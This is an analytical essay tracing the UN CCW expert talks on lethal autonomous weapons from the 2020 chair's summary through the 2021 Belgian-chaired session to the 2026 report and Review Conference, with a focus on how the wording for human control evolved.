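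Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School quote the Summary repeatedly in *Areas of Alignment*, their August 2021 study of the September meeting. They describe it as including Gjorgjinski's personal observations on the debate and the written submissions. The list of submissions has 30 papers from states, matching Minor's count, and one from the International Committee of the Red Cross. It includes Russia's paper, so the Summary covers the Russian position to some extent even though Russia missed the debate. Like the meeting's agenda, the Summary covers humanitarian law early and the human role later. Gjorgjinski annexed the eleven guiding principles to it.

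In the passages that Human Rights Watch quotes, Gjorgjinski discussed human control in more detail than Kārkliņš had in his six points. He wrote that the use of force must reflect "human agency and human intention" and that humans must make the judgements needed to authorise it. He also wrote that operators, particularly those in the chain of command, must know enough about a system to be confident that it will work as intended in a particular attack. He listed the ability to deactivate or override a weapon among the characteristics of human-machine interaction, and mentioned predictability several times. He recorded that "several delegations" thought it relevant to limit how long and how far a weapon operates and which of its functions are autonomous, which restored time and area, both missing from the six points, to the chair's text. He also warned that biased data could make it harder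 to comply with the law and could amplify social biases, including those of gender and race.

Human Rights Watch was looking for the elements of a treaty, and it quotes nothing from the Summary on legal review and little on accountability beyond the sentence about the chain of command. Bruun's account of the session shows what Gjorgjinski had to summarise on these subjects. Most delegations called legal reviews critical. Chile and Switzerland replied, in effect, that outsiders know little about how states conduct them and that autonomous weapons are technically hard to review. They asked states to share more information. On accountability, Brazil and Germany, like the United States, suggested considering designers and developers as well as commanders.

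### "Widely held view" and "emerging consensus"

Gjorgjinski reported a "widely held view" that humanitarian law requires "human control, involvement or judgement over weapons and the use of force". He also saw an "emerging consensus" that armed forces cannot lawfully use "fully autonomous weapon systems beyond human control".

Human Rights Watch counted the terms states used at the meeting. Of the 46 states that spoke, at least 30 (65 per cent) said "human control". At least 16 of those 30 (35 per cent of all speakers) referred to "meaningful human control". The second figure includes states that mentioned it as a term others embraced, so fewer may have adopted it themselves.

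The count is consistent with the "widely held view" but does not prove it, because it measures vocabulary and Gjorgjinski was describing a legal opinion. A delegate can call human control important for moral reasons, or as good military practice, without believing that the law already requires it. Italy did make the legal claim, telling the Group that human control is fundamental to complying with humanitarian law. The United States denied it, at least for "control" as such. Gjorgjinski's wording is also broader than the term Human Rights Watch counted, since it includes "involvement" and "judgement" and covers control over weapons as well as over the use of force. Sweden and Mexico spoke of control over the use of force, which a commander might exercise by deciding on an attack, whereas most states that addressed the matter wanted control over the weapon itself. "Widely held" seems fair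 because Gjorgjinski's sentence includes so many alternatives. Bruun goes further than Gjorgjinski and writes that the Group "agreed" that human control should guide the future framework, which is rather strong for a meeting that took no decisions.

"Emerging consensus" is harder to defend. Two-thirds of the speakers at a meeting that fewer than half of the parties attended is far from consensus as the CCW practises it, and Russia, which could have objected, was absent. Still, the proposition is so narrow that hardly any government would want to dispute it. No state was defending a weapon beyond human control, but states disagreed about which weapons those are. A government that regards limits set before launch as control could accept Gjorgjinski's sentence and keep the circling aircraft. He may well have been right about the consensus, but only because his sentence doesn't settle which weapons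 are beyond human control.

The words a state used are also a poor guide to its views on a treaty. India, Japan and the Netherlands are among the 16 states in the count for "meaningful human control", and Bruun names all three among those that opposed starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch argues that requiring meaningful human control is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it. That logic is sound, but a state that believes existing law already requires such control doesn't need a new prohibition.

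Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and coordinates the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so some of its figures should be read with care. Docherty told the meeting on its third day that "at least three-quarters" of states had focused on human control, a higher share than her organisation's later count supports. *Areas of Alignment* also describes the same 13 states once as objecting to the use of autonomous weapons against people and once as seriously concerned about delegating life-and-death decisions to the weapons. The second description is weaker, because a state could have that concern and still accept a weapon that attacks soldiers under close supervision.

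The study's largest claim is that a majority of CCW parties agree on the need for a new treaty. Too many parties were absent from the September meeting for it alone to show this, so the claim depends heavily on statements by groups of states. The Campaign counted more than 65 parties behind such statements, just over half of the total, including the Non-Aligned Movement. India belongs to that movement but argued in September that a treaty would be counterproductive.

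## What did the 2021 talks under the Belgian chair take from the exercise?

Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium chaired the Group in 2021. He inherited about thirty papers from states and two chairs' summaries of them, but no agreed report from 2020. Russia was also disputing the status of the only meeting at which states had discussed the papers.

### Russia's challenge to the 2020 meeting

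Russia had wanted to postpone the talks until delegates could meet in person again, and it was absent when the other delegations went ahead with a mixed session in September 2020. It had never missed a meeting of the Group before, and Just Security's *an enduring impasse on autonomous weapons* found no public explanation for its absence. At the end of the week, Chile's delegate said the talks needed the absent "bear". The delegations planned another session for 2 to 6 November, but the pandemic prevented it.

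On 13 April 2021, six days before Gjorgjinski issued his summary, Russia submitted a paper on "the status of meetings in 2020", which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The official list of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) includes a Russian working paper on the status of the Chairperson's summary. Its title gives no year, so it could also refer to a summary that Pecsteen issued in December. Together with the push for postponement, the titles suggest that Russia did not accept the September week as an official session, or the summary as a record of the Group's work. In Bruun's view, arguments about format had largely replaced debate in 2020, and some states, "Russia in particular", may have exploited this to halt the process.

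The dispute affected how much of the summary Pecsteen could treat as agreed. The Group adopts its reports by consensus, which means every party has accepted every sentence, so a later chair can reuse one and expect the parties to accept it again. A chair's summary is not adopted this way. Pecsteen could take ideas from Gjorgjinski's, but he could not present an "emerging consensus" from a meeting without Russia as something Russia had accepted. If the session did not count as a meeting of the Group, the summary had even less standing, as one diplomat's account of an informal discussion.

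Even so, the summary's status probably mattered less than Russia's views. A Russian delegate at the September 2020 meeting could have blocked an agreed report just as easily.

### A new round of papers

Pecsteen wrote to delegations on 26 April 2021, a week after the Chairperson's Summary appeared. Kārkliņš had asked each state how it put the guiding principles into practice at home. The 2021 papers are instead headed "possible consensus recommendations" on the normative and operational framework, so governments now had to propose wording that others might accept.

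In 2021 the Group still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and much of the year's argument was over the wording of non-binding recommendations. Complete agreement would have produced advice to the Review Conference, which could then have adopted a declaration or opened negotiations.

The clearest continuity with 2020 is that seven of the nine states behind that year's joint commentary submitted another joint paper. The other two were Belgium, whose ambassador now chaired the talks, and Germany, which wrote with France. Canada sent a commentary on the guiding principles, a year after Kārkliņš had asked for such papers, and another on possible recommendations.

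New alliances also formed. Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay started a group that had grown to 13 members by the end of the year, according to Bruun in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's chapter on 2021. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote a joint paper that built on Chile's "four elements of further work" and credited Chile in its title, although Chile was on the other side of the treaty question.

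Participants discussed the written submissions online from 28 June. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapons show the imperative of prohibition* gives 2 July as the end date, but its page on the year's sessions, *2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, gives 5 July. The Group then met in Geneva for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year. Pecsteen circulated versions of a chair's paper on 6 and 9 August, a revised version on 20 September and an addendum on ethics on 29 September.

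### How much of the chair's paper came from 2020?

Bruun writes that the paper consolidated proposals from several areas. The most clearly traceable borrowing is from 2021, when Pecsteen followed a French and German proposal to distinguish "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons. States would prohibit fully autonomous weapons as inherently unlawful and regulate partially autonomous ones.

Several delegations doubted that levels of autonomy could support such a rule. The circling aircraft, for instance, sounds partially autonomous because its commander has fixed the area and the hours, but fully autonomous because it picks its own targets and may be out of contact. Most delegations, including Austria and the United States, preferred to regulate weapons by how armed forces use them. Delegations had said much the same in September 2020.

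Pecsteen submitted concrete proposals on human control while a weapon is in use. The Group did not agree on them, but it did agree that identifying good practice would be important. Delegations also debated again whether the law requires people to exercise "control", "judgement" or "involvement". Gjorgjinski had listed the same three words together in his summary, but states had been arguing over them for years, so the overlap is not evidence that anyone was using his text. A majority wanted the term "human control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it, and the Group did not adopt it.

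The debate also weakened Gjorgjinski's report of a "widely held view" on what humanitarian law requires. France, Japan, Russia and the United States said that the law does not explicitly require human involvement and that giving some tasks to machines could improve compliance. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross replied that the law calls for value judgements which people cannot delegate to a machine. The view could still be widely held despite its four opponents, but it could not become a consensus recommendation.

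The link to the commentaries is best documented for legal review. The Group agreed that autonomous weapons pose particular difficulties for reviewers and that states would benefit from sharing good practices. Bruun cites Kārkliņš's commonalities paper, which had already made the first point about the technology's unusual features. But Bruun also cites the Group's 2019 report, so the agreement did not begin with the commentaries. A scholar's citation also does not show that Pecsteen drew on Kārkliņš's paper when he wrote his own. Pecsteen's paper reopened the question of whether reviews should follow international standards. India, which regarded reviews as a national matter, called the paper overly prescriptive.

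The Group discussed accountability in more detail than before. Many delegations, including the seven states and the five that wrote with the United States, stressed a "responsible human chain of command and control". That wording comes almost unchanged from guiding principle (d) in the 2019 text. Austria and Cuba pointed out that "human responsibility", the term in the chair's paper, is not a legal term. A state's responsibility for what its forces do is different from a commander's guilt for a war crime, and a recommendation that uses one phrase for both would leave a court or an investigator with little to apply.

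The 2021 debate resembles the Chairperson's Summary most closely on the subject of biased data. Gjorgjinski had warned that bias could make it harder to comply with the law. In 2021, Austria, the Group of 13, and Brazil, Chile and Mexico in a joint statement made the same argument, while Russia and the United States thought it was too early to include the subject in the recommendations. The subject had clearly gained support since 2020, but these delegations could have raised it without the summary.

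Support also grew for a "two-tier" approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The joint commentary of 2020 had favoured a similar combination, and most of its signatories were still arguing for it. They gained support from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in May 2021 recommended binding rules for the first time.

### Russia's paper of September 2021

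In its working paper of 27 September, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia committed itself to the understandings in the Group's reports of 2017, 2018 and 2019. It did not mention 2020, which fits its view of that year's meeting.

Russia's paper accepts human control in a form that each state chooses, but rejects the term "meaningful human control" as "generally not relevant to the law" and likely to politicise the discussion. It rejects "form and degree of human involvement" for the same reasons. That phrase is close to the "type and extent of human involvement or control" in Kārkliņš's third common point, so Russia objected even to the wording of a question that the other delegations had treated as common ground.

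The legal argument against "meaningful human control" is only partly convincing. No treaty contains the phrase, and Russia is right that advocates of the phrase have not settled what "meaningful" adds. But negotiators regularly give new terms a legal meaning by defining them, so a term's absence from existing law is a weak reason to exclude it from a future text.

Russia opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium, and considered it premature even to negotiate rules of conduct. It called a universal mandatory mechanism for legal reviews "superfluous". It preferred that more states join Additional Protocol I and that parties withdraw their reservations to it. This would extend the duty of review to more countries but leave the reviews as private as before.

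Other parts of the paper are closer to the 2020 commentaries than Russia's reputation suggests. It lists developers and producers among those responsible, and assigns responsibility for an attack to the official who sets the weapon's task and orders its use. Russia also accepts that limits on tasks, targets, duration and area could make a weapon more predictable and so help users comply with the law. Many of the 2020 papers had discussed such limits. Russia did not offer to be bound by them, but it did not seem to be blocking any mention of them.

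### December 2021

For the Review Conference, Pecsteen proposed a political declaration recording what the Group had achieved and a new mandate for the Group to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far and wanted it to rest on past consensus, such as the guiding principles. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that a declaration that only repeated the principles would ignore the progress of recent years. Chile had feared in 2020 that the principles would become an end in themselves, and in December 2021 the more cautious states were treating them roughly that way, as the most they would accept.

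Delegations split along different lines over the proposed mandate. Several, including the African Group, wanted authority to negotiate a binding instrument. The United States objected to the word "instrument", saying it already suggested a binding one. Russia rejected the chair's proposal altogether and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. India also favoured a renewal.

Pecsteen asked delegations to accept "constructive ambiguity", a diplomatic term for wording that each side can read in its own way. The Group had done this in 2019 with the phrase "normative and operational framework". This time several delegations would not change their positions, and many others saw Russia as a major obstacle. The Group went through drafts of the report on 22 November and 6, 7 and 8 December, and ended with a few paragraphs that recorded little more than the lack of agreement. In one, the Group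 stated that it had considered proposals for conclusions and recommendations "but no consensus was reached".

The Group therefore issued a 2021 report, but it contained no substantive recommendations. Pecsteen's draft for the declaration became a Chairperson's summary, the same kind of document that Gjorgjinski had issued in April. Sixteen states, including all nine from the 2020 joint commentary, complained in a joint statement, saying that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

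Informal consultations produced a compromise, which the Sixth Review Conference adopted later in December. The Group was to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" by consensus, "building upon the recommendations and conclusions contained in the reports" of the Group. The Group had no report for 2020, and its 2021 report had hardly any substance, so the agreed basis had essentially not changed since 2019. That basis did not include the commentaries or either chair's summary, but any state could submit their contents as a new proposal. The conference gave the Group ten days in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired those meetings, according to the Group's report for that year, United Nations (2022).

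### From the rolling text to the 2026 report

The Group agreed on reports again in 2022 and 2023. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* says the 2023 text concluded, among other things, that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. This conclusion resembles one of Kārkliņš's six points and the earlier guiding principle (b).

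For 2024 to 2026, the CCW parties asked the Group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, *Provisional agenda*). The last four words addressed the objection the United States had made to "instrument" in 2021. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the Group in all three years, a role he describes in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He worked with a "rolling text", a single draft that a chair revises as delegations comment. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists three updates of the passage on characterisation alone between 27 and 30 August 2024.

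By 2025, the working phrase for the human role was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It was the subject of a background paper by In den Bosch, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Kārkliņš's paper also included the idea that control depends on context, but similar ideas had already appeared in guiding principle (c) and an American paper of 2018.

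| Date | Text | Words for the human role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Guiding principle (c) | "human-machine interaction" |
| September 2020 | Commonalities paper | human "involvement or control" |
| April 2021 | Chairperson's Summary | "human control, involvement or judgement" |
| December 2021 | Report of the Group | No agreed term |
| 2025 | In den Bosch's background paper | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
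| September 2026 | Report of the Group | Responsible human command and control |

According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference that the Group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of the report's contents is in a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Under the report, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, a return to principle (d). The report also repeats from principle (b) that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The article does not make clear whether "context-appropriate human judgement and control" remained elsewhere in the report.

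The 2026 text is more specific than the principles about what users should do. Under it, states should suitably limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and should make it possible to stop or disable the weapon as far as feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much. These measures closely resemble ones that states suggested in 2020, but six years of further proposals came in between, and no record shows that the measures came directly from the commentaries.

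The description of the weapons excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It would therefore exclude a missile that homes in on a tank its operator has picked, but would cover the circling aircraft. The aircraft's limits of five kilometres and two hours would count in its favour. Whether it needed a radio link would depend on what its government considered feasible, much as under the American commentary of 2020.

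*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the legal blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Human Rights Watch argued in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the Group's progress but was a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross was more critical of the content, noting that the Group had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and that a prohibition on unpredictable weapons had been dropped despite broad support.

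The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over observers' rights on the opening day, and the conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol by 2027. All but Panama had signed the joint commentary of 2020. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

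The conference endorsed the Group's elements and told it to turn them into a document by 2028, again without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞, the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The Group must also recommend what legal form the document should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. It must do so by consensus, so a single party can still block that recommendation. Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, to urge the CCW parties to start negotiating. Russia and the United States were among the five that voted against.
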